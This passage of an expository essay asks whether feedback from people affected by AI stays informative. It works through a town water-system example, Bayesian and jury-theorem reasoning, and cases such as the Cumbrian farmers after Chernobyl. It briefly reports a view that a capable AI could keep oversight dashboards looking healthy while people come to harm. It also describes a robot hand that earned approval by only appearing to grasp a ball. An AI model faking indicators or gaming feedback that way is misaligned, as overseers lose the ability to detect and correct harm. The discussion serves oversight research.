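# Does feedback from affected people stay informative when AI actions exceed lay understanding?

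## Feedback, audit and actions that people cannot evaluate

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Some researchers treat alignment as a problem that developers can solve before release by writing down what the system must and must not do, training it accordingly and having examiners check the result. Others hold that no such list stays right for long, and that a system stays aligned only if the people it affects can keep correcting it. Their position assumes that the corrections carry information about what the system did, which is easy to accept when a chatbot gets a train time wrong but much less obvious when most people could not evaluate the system's actions even if they tried.

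Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its water supply. The system decides when to run each pump, how much water to draw from the river and how much from the aquifer (the water-bearing rock under the town), how to treat the water and what to charge for it. Residents notice changes in taste, pressure and price at once, but not a small yearly fall in the aquifer's water level or a contaminant that makes people ill after twenty years. Few of them could follow the pumping strategy even if the water company published it.

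### Who is affected, and whom developers ask

*Affected people* are those whose lives an AI system's actions change, whether or not they use or understand the system. In the town, they include everyone who drinks the water, even infants, and farmers outside town whose wells reach the same aquifer. The system's users are a few operators at the water company. The raters whom a developer paid to compare answers during the underlying model's training may live on another continent.

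Researchers classify the people affected by AI in different ways. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, calls people "passive stakeholders" if they feel a system's effects without contributing to its outcomes. For a tool that screens job candidates, its examples include the candidates' families, who bear the economic effects of a rejection. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, groups end users with directly affected people and puts data workers, who annotate or moderate training data, in a separate class. The study found that these workers had little information, few opportunities to consent and little agency, so even people employed to give feedback do not have much influence.

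In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential paper on training a model on human ratings, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their model followed the preferences of the labelers they had hired, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and the customers whose prompts supplied the training data. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they named the broader population that a model may affect, directly or indirectly, as another group to consider.

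The substitution matters because the groups know different things. A rater comparing two written answers about well management can tell which one reads better, but will not drink the water. An operator sees the pumps and the logs, and answers to a manager who watches costs. A resident drinks the water but cannot see inside the plant. Replacing one group's judgement with another's changes what the feedback is about, even if everybody is honest and careful. Guidance for developers has not helped much. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of published AI ethics toolkits, found that they mention indirect stakeholders and marginalised populations but describe their role only in phrases such as "raising concerns" and "providing input".

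### How feedback reaches a system

*Feedback* here means any signal from affected people, such as a rating, correction, complaint, refusal or vote, that can change the system. A complaint that nobody reads therefore does not count. Civic AI, a project by Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and Oxford researcher Caroline Green, applies a similar test of whether affected people can contest outcomes and force repair.

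Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, people first write example answers for the model to imitate. They then compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose, and then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. This procedure does not measure whether an answer was good for anyone. The reward model predicts approval, so whatever the raters overlook is also missing from the training signal. A paid rater's judgement is not feedback from affected people, though a resident's thumbs-down on the water company's chatbot could be used in the same process.

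Complaints and appeals both work after the fact. People complain to report a harm and appeal to ask someone to reverse a particular decision. A comment under Tang's forum post *plurality and 6pack care* describes how this might work for a chatbot that helps flood victims apply for emergency cash. People send voice notes or texts in their own language, and each person gets a link showing how the city used their words, with a button for "that's not what I meant".

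People can also vote on the rules a system must follow. *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) describes how Taiwan dealt with a flood of AI-generated investment scams on social media. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking citizens what to do. Then 447 people, chosen to mirror the population by age, education, region and occupation, deliberated at tables of ten. Within months new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and by 2025, by Tang's account, the scam advertisements had gone. Tang helped to lead the programme, so this is an advocate's evidence, but it is still a real case of lay people shaping a response to AI. Tang has explained elsewhere that participants in similar assemblies vote suggestions for an AI system's code of conduct up or down over several rounds.

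The routes differ in how much a person has to know. A resident who rates an answer must be able to judge it, while one who complains about brown water only needs to have seen it. A resident can vote for a rule that the aquifer may never fall below a certain level without knowing anything about pumping, but checking whether the system follows that rule takes a monitoring well and someone who can interpret its readings.

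### What an audit is

That person is doing a small part of an *audit*, which is an inspection of a system against stated criteria by appointed examiners with special access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define audits of the most capable AI systems more fully. Independent third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. That access covers model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The paper describes four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

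An auditor of the town's water system would have the control logs, the laboratory and the training to interpret both. The residents have none of these, but they are present every day and nobody has told them in advance what to look for. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors partly on the ground that outsiders are affected by AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. Auditors also have to judge what the system did, however, and their special access may not be enough for them to evaluate actions that residents cannot.

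### The dispute over continuous correction

People who trust fixed constraints hope that someone can state what a safe system is and then check for it. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that tests the system against both. In the thread under Tang's post, a pseudonymous AI safety writer called plex makes the related argument that a society of small, well-behaved local systems will eventually lose out to systems that pursue goals without limit, unless there are formal guarantees that AI systems will not do so.

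In that thread, Tang describes alignment as a dynamic capability that a society has to keep exercising, or "alignment-by-process". The Civic AI site's slogan for this is "Alignment is not solved once. It is maintained in public." At least the first half of the slogan has fairly broad academic support. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes value alignment as iterative and two-way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that solutions that assume a fixed objective or a stable environment will eventually fail as systems drift from the conditions they were designed for. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, adds that AI systems may change the values people later use to evaluate them, and calls for continuous monitoring instead of one-time certification.

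None of this yet establishes that affected people should do the correcting. Großmann wants developers and affected institutions to respond when harm emerges, and assigns no special role to affected individuals. Audits can also be repeated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls existing technical methods indispensable and offers civic participation as a complement. Supporters of audits and supporters of civic participation are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and their remaining disagreement is over how far feedback from affected people can be relied on.

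Civic AI gives two reasons for relying on feedback from affected people. The first is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect their lives, whether or not their input improves those decisions. The second is that feedback helps correct errors. According to the Civic AI FAQ, affected communities catch failures that central monitoring misses "because the people who feel the failure write the test". This second reason is a factual claim, and it holds only where people do feel the failure.

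To correct a system, a person apparently has to judge what it did. Feedback is informative only if what people are likely to say depends on whether the action was good or bad for them. If residents approve of the water equally often whether the system is helping or harming them, their approval is not informative. Civic AI concedes part of this point, namely that when a system optimising "far beyond our comprehension" goes wrong, people cannot step in before the consequences spread.

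In a published conversation with plex, Tang suggested displaying human preferences on local and regional dashboards so that nobody could miss a divergence. plex thought this might work for systems much more capable than today's, but perhaps not for long, because capabilities grow exponentially. Beyond that point, plex expected a system to be able to keep the indicators looking healthy while people came to harm in ways they did not know were possible. Civic AI proposes that communities set limits slowly and in advance, and that the system pause automatically when it breaches one. Residents then don't have to judge each action, but a limit on nitrate would not trigger a pause for a contaminant that nobody thought to list.

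### Late consequences and opaque strategies

*Lay understanding* is what a person without specialist training can work out about an action with ordinary time and effort. An action can exceed it because its consequences come late or happen far away, or because the person cannot follow the strategy behind it. Either problem can occur without the other.

An action can have delayed consequences even when no advanced AI is involved. In 1958 the Chilean city of Antofagasta, in one of the driest regions on Earth, opened a 300-kilometre pipeline that markedly increased its water supply. The new source also raised the arsenic in the water about ninefold, according to *Evaluation of lung oxidative stress and inflammatory state*. *Mortality in Young Adults following in Utero and Childhood Exposure to Arsenic* (Smith, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) puts the concentration at 870 micrograms per litre until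 a removal plant opened in 1970, when the city had 125,000 inhabitants. *Rapid Reduction in Breast Cancer Mortality With Inorganic Arsenic in Drinking Water*, another study of the region, reports that cancers from arsenic usually begin more than ten years after exposure starts, and that lung and bladder cancers may still appear 40 years after exposure falls. A survey of households in 1959 would probably have found them pleased with the pipeline. Anyone could understand the plan to bring more water from the mountains, but the households did not yet know its result.

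People's senses can even mislead them about safety. The World Health Organization notes in its drinking-water guidelines that people naturally distrust water that looks dirty or tastes unpleasant, although these qualities may not directly affect health, and that they may switch to a source that is more pleasant but less safe. An AI system that learned from complaints about taste could likewise learn to favor better-tasting water over safer water.

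Distance, like delay, hides consequences. Civic AI reports that after Taiwan's law removed the scam advertisements at home, a Reuters investigation found that Meta had rerouted them to nearby countries without such a law. Taiwanese citizens could sincerely have reported full success while the harm moved to people outside the assembly.

An opaque strategy is a different case. The water system might let a reservoir run low before a storm, or pump at three in the morning because it forecasts higher electricity prices. A resident who sees the low reservoir may complain about a sound decision. But people often don't need to follow the strategy. A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a forum post about supervising AI, considers an AI that solves mazes and concludes that a judge can look at where it ends up and the resources it used, as long as the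 route has no troubling side effects. Similarly, anyone can check one result of the pumping schedule by seeing whether the kitchen tap runs properly at seven in the morning. When the strategy is plain, people can object to a late consequence before it arrives. For example, a resident who reads that the company will draw twice as much water from the aquifer as the rain puts back doesn't need to wait for the wells to fail. The hard cases combine an opaque strategy with a late or distant result.

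### Evaluation becomes expensive before it becomes impossible

The same forum post discusses scalable oversight, the search for ways to assess an AI system's actions that keep working when the system is very capable. It argues that the number of actions is a more central problem than actions too subtle for any human to understand, which are what people usually imagine. Humans could understand any given action if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes so many actions that only limited human labour is available for each. The post therefore argues that, in most of the cases that matter, it is wrong to divide actions into those that humans can evaluate and those that they cannot.

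Suppose the town's system resets its pumps and valves every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and a hydrologist needs an hour to judge whether one of those decisions was sound. Checking a single day's decisions would take 288 hours, or 36 working days. The hydrologist could evaluate any one of these decisions, but the town can only pay to have a small sample checked.

Judging an action takes less skill than performing it. A participant in the same thread points out that someone reviewing a software change submitted by an AI need not know the best solution, only how good the submitted one is. But even that can be slow. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI alignment, gives the example of a book summary. The evaluator has to read the whole book to be sure the summary is right, and a tired evaluator may approve whatever sounds plausible.

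Oversight may also produce too few judgements for the money or produce them too late, and these problems need different fixes. A laboratory that takes three weeks to test a water sample could be accurate and cheap, but the town would have drunk the water before the results arrived.

The definition of lay understanding includes "ordinary time and effort", which for a resident is perhaps an evening. Much of what a resident can't evaluate in an evening, they could work out in a month, or a specialist could in a day. Giving people AI-written critiques, letting them judge once they have seen the outcome, and referring the question to an expert they trust are all attempts to get a usable judgement with less time and effort than a full evaluation would take. These methods can help most when time and effort are the obstacle. For some actions, according to the post, checking a single one would take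 more than the AI project's entire budget, so it makes no practical difference whether the evaluation is unaffordable or impossible.

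## What it means for feedback to be informative

Feedback can carry information about an action that nobody has evaluated. For example, a resident who knows nothing about pumps may still complain more often when the water system harms her than when it does not. Anyone who knows how often she complains in each case can learn something from her complaint, even if her explanation of the problem is wrong.

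### How much one complaint reveals

Write F for a piece of feedback, such as a complaint, and Y for the outcome of an action for the people it affects, which for simplicity is either good or bad. F is informative about Y if

P(F | Y bad) ≠ P(F | Y good)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of a complaint when the outcome is bad. The left-hand side divided by the right-hand side is the *likelihood ratio*. A complaint is uninformative when this ratio is 1 and becomes more informative as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction.

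Bayes' rule turns these rates into the number that the town actually wants, which is the probability of harm once a complaint has arrived:

P(Y bad | F) = P(F | Y bad) × P(Y bad) / P(F)

Here P(F) is the overall probability of a complaint, whether the outcome is good or bad. The rule is easier to use in odds form, where the odds of harm after the complaint equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

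Suppose the system makes changes to the water treatment, and 10% of them harm a particular household. The household complains after 80% of the harmful changes and 20% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 changes, the 100 harmful ones lead to 80 complaints and the 900 harmless ones lead to 180. So 80 of the 260 complaints follow real harm, and a complaint raises the probability of harm from 10% to about 31%. The household stays silent after 20 harmful changes and 720 harmless ones, so silence lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.7%.

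Each complaint from this household triples the probability that something is wrong, but more than two thirds of its complaints are false alarms because harm is rare. A water company that looked only at the share of false alarms might start ignoring the complaints.

If the household complained after half of the harmful changes and half of the harmless ones, the probability of harm would stay at 10% whether it complained or not. The same would be true if both rates were 90%, or if both were zero. If the people of Antofagasta were as likely to be pleased with water containing arsenic as with safe water, the satisfaction of 125,000 inhabitants gave the city no information about arsenic.

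A second household can add to the evidence. If households have the same complaint rates and are *independent*, each complaint multiplies the odds of harm by four, so two complaints raise the probability of harm to 64% and three raise it to about 88%. Households are independent if, once we know whether the change was harmful, one household's complaint does not alter the probability of another's. This condition is hard to meet, and much of the argument below depends on it.

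### Comparing two sources of feedback

A town may have to choose between sources of feedback, such as a telephone complaint line and a survey. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) works out when one source is better than another for every possible decision. Blackwell's "experiments" are anything that produces observations whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, so a complaint line counts as one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an economic version, in which one signal is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with it. Such a decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the best expected result.

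Suppose a clerk at the water company records a random quarter of the cases wrongly, entering complaints as silence and silence as complaints. The records are then a scrambled copy of what the household did. Anyone with the original responses could produce equally bad records by flipping a random quarter of them, so the records can't be more useful than the originals. Blackwell proved that this holds for any scrambling and any decision. He also proved the converse for cases with only two states of the world, such as harmful and harmless: if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is equivalent to a scrambled copy of the first. He left open whether the converse held with more states. Other mathematicians proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

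The scrambling must not add new evidence. A clerk who looks at the river on the way to work and corrects the records to match has added a second source. A summary of complaints, whether a person or an AI system writes it, cannot contain more information about the water than the complaints did, unless the writer draws on something else. The summary may still help a manager who has no time to read ten thousand complaints, though Blackwell's ideal decision-maker would not need that help.

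Suppose a harmful change costs the town 100 units, and the town can prevent the harm by taking a precaution after any change. The table shows the lowest average cost per change the town can achieve with different sources. The last row adds calls from residents who have fallen ill, which come after 50% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones.

| Source of feedback | Precaution costs 5 | Precaution costs 10 | Precaution costs 20 |
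|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Household's complaints | 3.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Clerk's scrambled records | 5.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Calls about illness | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The scrambled records are never worth more than the original complaints. In two of the three columns they are worth nothing, even though they are still informative, since a recorded complaint raises the probability of harm from 10% to about 17%. If the precaution costs 20, that increase isn't enough to justify taking it. If it costs 5, the town should take it after every change anyway. To be useful, feedback has to be informative enough to change what somebody does.

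Whether a town should prefer the complaints or the illness calls depends on the cost of precautions. Complaints miss fewer harmful changes, so they are better when precautions are cheap, while illness calls raise fewer false alarms and are better when precautions are expensive. Blackwell's ordering leaves many such pairs unranked. Blackwell noted in his 1953 paper that when there are only two states, all methods of comparison agree and reduce to comparing these two kinds of error.

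### Informative feedback can be wrong, insincere or unsure

Feedback does not have to be accurate, honest or confident to be informative. A household that dislikes the taste of properly treated water might complain after 80% of the harmless changes and 20% of the harmful ones. It would be wrong four times out of five, and its complaints would have a likelihood ratio of one quarter. But for a town that knows this, a complaint lowers the probability of harm to 2.7% and silence raises it to 31%, so this household is exactly as informative as the first one.

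The town has to know which kind of household it is dealing with. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, it expects a 50% chance of a complaint whether a change is harmful or harmless, so it learns nothing from whether the household complains. The political philosophers Goodin and Estlund describe the same problem with crowds in a 2004 article on majority voting. If 60% of a large electorate vote for a proposition and 40% against, the theory implies that the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time, and the votes alone can't settle which. To find out which kind of household it has, the town would need some past cases in which it learned by other means, such as laboratory tests, whether the water was harmful.

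Sincerity alone does not determine whether feedback is informative. Residents who honestly report that the water seems fine are uninformative about a contaminant that none of them can detect. Residents who exaggerate in the hope of a rebate may still be informative if they exaggerate more when the water is bad. Their complaints become uninformative only if they would complain just as often about good water. Lying makes complaints less useful when it narrows the gap between the complaint rates for good and bad water, or when it changes those rates without anyone noticing.

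Confidence is a second signal and needs its own pair of rates, which are how often residents feel certain when they are right and how often they feel certain when they are wrong. Their certainty adds information if the first rate is higher, but adds none if they feel certain about everything. The size of a majority can also mislead. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examines a formula of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet for independent and equally competent jurors. By that formula, the probability that the majority is right depends on the jurors' competence and the number of votes by which the majority leads, not on the size of the jury or the percentage. If each resident is right 60% of the time, a 10–0 vote that the water is harmful therefore gives the same information as a 55–45 vote, though it looks far more convincing. Each multiplies the odds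 of harm by about 58, because every vote on one side cancels a vote on the other.

Whether feedback is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is informative. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe an old debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair, and note that people have defended democracy on either ground or on both. Civic AI's first argument for feedback, that people deserve a say in decisions that affect their lives, is about fairness. Residents may have a right to be heard about who pays for the water, or about how much risk the town should accept, even if their views contain no information about arsenic. Conversely, a company that secretly read residents' medical records might get excellent information about the water without having any right to it.

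### What more people can repair

The best-known argument for asking many people is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the judges are right independently of one another, then a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. This probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, whose bias becomes apparent after enough tosses.

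With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to reflect the way individual judges lean, whether that is towards the right answer or the wrong one.

Under the theorem, a majority of weak judges can be reliable, but only if there are enough judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, if each judge is right 60% of the time, it takes at least 17 judges for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time. It takes 71 judges at 55%, 1,771 at 51%, and 7,083 at 50.5%. Residents whose individual judgements are only slightly better than chance can therefore be reliable as a majority in a town, though perhaps not on a single street.

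Adding people can also make a majority vote worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if newcomers are much less competent than existing members, their weaker judgement can outweigh the benefit of a larger group. A vote among the ten households beside a contaminated well might give a better answer than a vote of the whole town. An analyst who knew how accurate each household was could avoid the problem by giving less weight to the weaker judges, but a simple vote count weights everyone equally.

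Collecting feedback from more people reduces *noise*, meaning mistakes that different people make for unrelated reasons. For example, one resident had a cold and another mixed up the dates. Across many people, such mistakes tend to cancel out. A *shared error* is a mistake that many people make for the same reason, so adding more people does not cancel it.

### The ceiling that shared errors set

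Residents can share an error without speaking to each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have seen the same evidence or learned to interpret it the same way. These common causes usually make their judgments right or wrong together. If one resident misjudges the water, that is evidence that something about it is misleading, so the neighbours are more likely to have misjudged it too.

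Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, calculated how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. In the classical model, the truth affects each juror's vote directly, as if each had inspected the crime scene separately and found a new clue. In their model, the truth affects a single body of evidence, and the jurors see only that evidence. It can be misleading, as in their example of wind carrying an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If ten jurors have voted to acquit a guilty defendant, the evidence is probably misleading, and the eleventh is likely to acquit as well.

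As the jury grows, its majority comes to match the verdict of an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as possible but is still wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding jurors averages out errors in how people interpret the evidence, but it doesn't correct the evidence itself. The probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher.

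Suppose everyone in a town judges the safety of the water by how clear it looks, and clarity is a correct guide in 70% of cases, whether the water is safe or harmful. Each resident interprets the clarity properly 90% of the time. One resident is then right about 66% of the time, either by properly reading a correct guide (0.7 × 0.9) or by misreading an incorrect one (0.3 × 0.1). A majority of 101 residents is right about 70% of the time, and so is a majority of ten million. If the residents' errors were independent, a majority of 101 people who were each right 66% of the time would be right in more than 99.9% of cases.

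The ceiling also limits how sure anyone should be after the vote. If the probability of harm is 10% beforehand, a unanimous verdict from this enormous town that the water is harmful raises it to only about 21%, whereas a single complaint from the household in the first example raised it to 31%. Dietrich and List conclude that, for the same reason, even a unanimous jury of ten million might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

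The ceiling need not be as sharp as in this example, since people rarely have exactly the same evidence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources whose numerical estimates have correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent sources. In the simplest case, n residents estimate the water's quality with equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation r. By a standard formula, their average is then as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten residents are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a thousand are worth just under five, and no number of residents is worth more than five.

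A town can do more about this by finding people who have different evidence than by finding more people who have the same evidence. For example, a farmer who measures the depth of a well does not depend on how clear the water looks. If the farmer shares that measurement in a discussion, everyone else can judge from more sources. But their judgements then depend more on the same sources, so the town should not treat them as though each person had measured a well.

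### Informative about what?

A crowd can be right most of the time but still reliably wrong about one kind of case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people plausibly do better than chance across a wide range of questions but worse than chance on the narrower set where the evidence is misleading. For example, a water company could truthfully report that residents' judgements had been right in 90% of past cases, even if the other 10% all involved the same odourless contaminant.

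A single response can also be informative about one thing but not another. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as though it had grasped it. Their approval was poor evidence of what the hand had done. But if the developer knows that they believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is good evidence that they wanted it to do so, and the developer can train the system to do that.

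Lang and Forré turn this into a general method. They describe an action by its features, each present to some degree, and suppose that a person likes or dislikes each feature by a certain amount. To calculate the action's value to the person, they multiply the degree to which each feature is present by how much the person likes it, then add up the results. They model the person's feedback the same way, but with the degree to which the person *believes* each feature is present. Someone who knows those beliefs can then infer what the person values from the feedback.

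This result is theoretical and depends on a good model of what people believe, which the paper acknowledges nobody can specify exactly. Even with a perfect model, some ambiguity may remain. If residents always believe that clear water is safe and cloudy water is unsafe, their ratings show how much they value clarity and safety together, but even unlimited ratings wouldn't show how much they value each one separately. Learning that would require asking them about water they believed to be clear but unsafe.

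The outcome Y in the definition therefore needs a precise description. "Good or bad for the people affected" usually covers several variables, and feedback may be informative about the total only because it is informative about one of them. Suppose 5% of the system's changes spoil the taste of the water, another 5% deplete the aquifer, and none does both. Residents complain after 80% of the changes that spoil the taste and, for unrelated reasons, after 20% of all others. A complaint raises the probability that the change was bad in some way from 10% to about 22%. But it slightly lowers the probability that the change depleted the aquifer, from 5% to about 4.3%, because bad taste is the likelier cause of a complaint. If the company fixes the taste, residents will complain after 20% of changes, whether or not those changes deplete the aquifer. The company will receive fewer complaints, and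 they will carry no information about the continuing depletion.

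## What affected people know without understanding the action

Residents who complain about the taste of their water may know nothing about the aquifer, but they are not guessing about the taste. They would know it just as well if the pumping strategy were ten times more complicated. Knowledge of this kind is the basis of the best argument for relying on affected people however capable AI systems become:

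1. Part of what an AI system should achieve is that people's lives go well by their own lights, meaning by standards that they themselves hold.
2. People have access to some of this that others lack. They taste the water, and they know what they had planned to do with the morning they spent waiting for it to run clear.
3. They have this access whether or not they understand what the system did.
4. So their feedback on this part of the outcome stays informative, however far the system's abilities exceed theirs.

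The last step follows if people's feedback depends only on what they experience. Let F again be a household's complaint, and write E for the taste of its water and S for the strategy that produced the taste. The condition is then

P(F | E, S) = P(F | E)

Once we know how the water tastes, learning the strategy does not change the probability that a household complains. Complaints are therefore as informative about the taste when a superhuman system runs the pumps as when a person turns the valves by hand. This argument covers only what people can perceive, which excludes a contaminant that takes twenty years to make anyone ill. Even for effects people can perceive, each of the argument's premises can fail.

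### The house, the feast and the shoe

In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account. The objection is that only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient well, and only people who know geometry can choose a good geometer. Aristotle replies partly that if the people are "not utterly degraded", they may together judge as well as the experts or better, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. As with a jury, this advantage shrinks when the members share the same errors.

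Aristotle also replies that in some arts even a single user can judge the product better than its maker. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

These examples involve different kinds of knowledge. A guest needs no training to know whether he enjoyed his dinner, but a pilot has learned to steer. The master of the house knows that the bedroom is cold, while the builder is more likely to notice that the foundations are sinking. The argument from first-hand knowledge therefore doesn't need Aristotle's stronger claim that the master is the better judge of the house. It requires only that the master knows something about living there that the builder does not.

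The American philosopher John Dewey made the narrower claim that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it (*The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey, 1927). The book defended participatory democracy against sceptics such as Walter Lippmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*. Dewey thought that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. He thought the strongest argument for voting was that it forces some consultation and discussion, which bring people's troubles to light.

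Dewey's division of labour suits the water system well. A resident reports that the water tastes of metal, and a hydrologist finds out why. But Dewey wanted the public to do more than report problems. He thought that people must also be able to judge how the facts that experts discover bear on their common concerns, and that nobody could tell how well they would do this while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts from them. That judgement takes some understanding, so a very capable system could put it out of people's reach even if they could still report the problems they experience.

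### What the Cumbrian farmers knew

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern England, where farmers graze sheep on open land. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, but the restrictions lasted 26 years (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). Brian Wynne and colleagues interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria during the early years of the restrictions, and *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne 1992) describes several occasions when the farmers were right and the officials were wrong.

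In one case scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the grass. They spread different amounts on different plots and fenced sheep into each. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming the open fells and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, which were less contaminated. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

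The farmers needed years of experience with sheep to make either correction, but they did not need to understand the chemistry of caesium. Wynne calls them specialists, and their knowledge was lay knowledge only to a radiation scientist. Somebody in London who ate the lamb was also affected, but could not have warned anyone about the fences. The case is therefore better evidence for consulting people who know the local conditions than for consulting everyone affected.

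A similar complaint came from the same county after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* quotes an interviewee from the farming sector who recalled officials searching by helicopter for half a million sheep that did not exist. The officials were using June counts from two years earlier, although it was May and lambing time, and "they just wouldn't have it" when people told them so. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the pattern Wynne found.

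The scientists' most serious mistake after Chernobyl was to assume that the soil of the Cumbrian hills would lock up caesium, as lowland clay does. In the hills' acidic, peaty soil the caesium stayed mobile, so the grass took it up again and the lambs kept eating it. The assumption had made a three-week ban look cautious. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, according to Nisbet, and early samples of Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram against a limit of 1,000, so on clean grass such a lamb would have fallen below the limit in about a week. The farmers could not see or taste caesium. By Wynne's account, scientists discovered the error themselves over the next two years because the readings stayed high, although some ecologists said afterwards that they had warned the government at the time.

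The farmers could also report what they wanted. In 1997 independent scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with them and other interested groups. One was to give sheep capsules of Prussian blue, a compound that reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. The farmers or the other groups rejected many of the proposals, and Nisbet lists harm to upland lamb's image as an organic product among the reasons. An expert could measure how much caesium a capsule kept out of a sheep, but would have had to ask the farmers whether that was worth the damage to their product's image.

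### Knowing the harm and knowing its cause

The farmers knew the restrictions threatened their livelihoods, but many did not believe Chernobyl was to blame. They suspected the nuclear plant at Sellafield, a few miles away. The contaminated area formed a crescent around it, and one farmer had noticed that steam from its cooling towers hit the hills just where the readings were highest. The farmers also remembered the secrecy after a reactor fire at the site in 1957, when it was called Windscale.

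Government scientists replied by citing the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises as material ages because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and two to one in fallout from Chernobyl. The scientists said that this "fingerprint" cleared Sellafield. According to Wynne, they later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to doubt the official account, though not all of the remaining caesium came from Sellafield. Their doubts rested largely on thirty years of feeling misled.

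People can know that something has harmed them and still be wrong, or only half right, about what it was. This matters for AI because a developer wants to know whether the system caused the harm. Suppose an AI system makes changes to water treatment, and the harmful ones turn a household's water brown 60% of the time. Independently, the pipes in the street turn the water brown 5% of the time. If the household complains only when its water is brown, and always does so then, it complains after 62% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of changes are harmful, a complaint raises the probability that the change was harmful to 58%. In a street whose old pipes turn the water brown half the time, the household complains after 80% of harmful changes and 50% of harmless ones, so a complaint raises that probability only to 15%, even though both households report the colour of their water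 accurately.

The town can recover much of the lost information by introducing each change in a randomly chosen half of the streets and comparing the number of complaints from each half. Residents would only have to report what came out of the tap, not what caused it. People can describe their own experience without understanding the action, but they often can't identify the cause unless they understand it. The feedback question "Did the system harm you?" requires them to do both.

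### What users can tell a language model

Even an accurate report may be of little use if the system or its developer already has the same information. Researchers have begun to test whether people add new information when they correct chatbots. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied the corrections and complaints that users type during conversations, which earlier research had found too noisy to use effectively.

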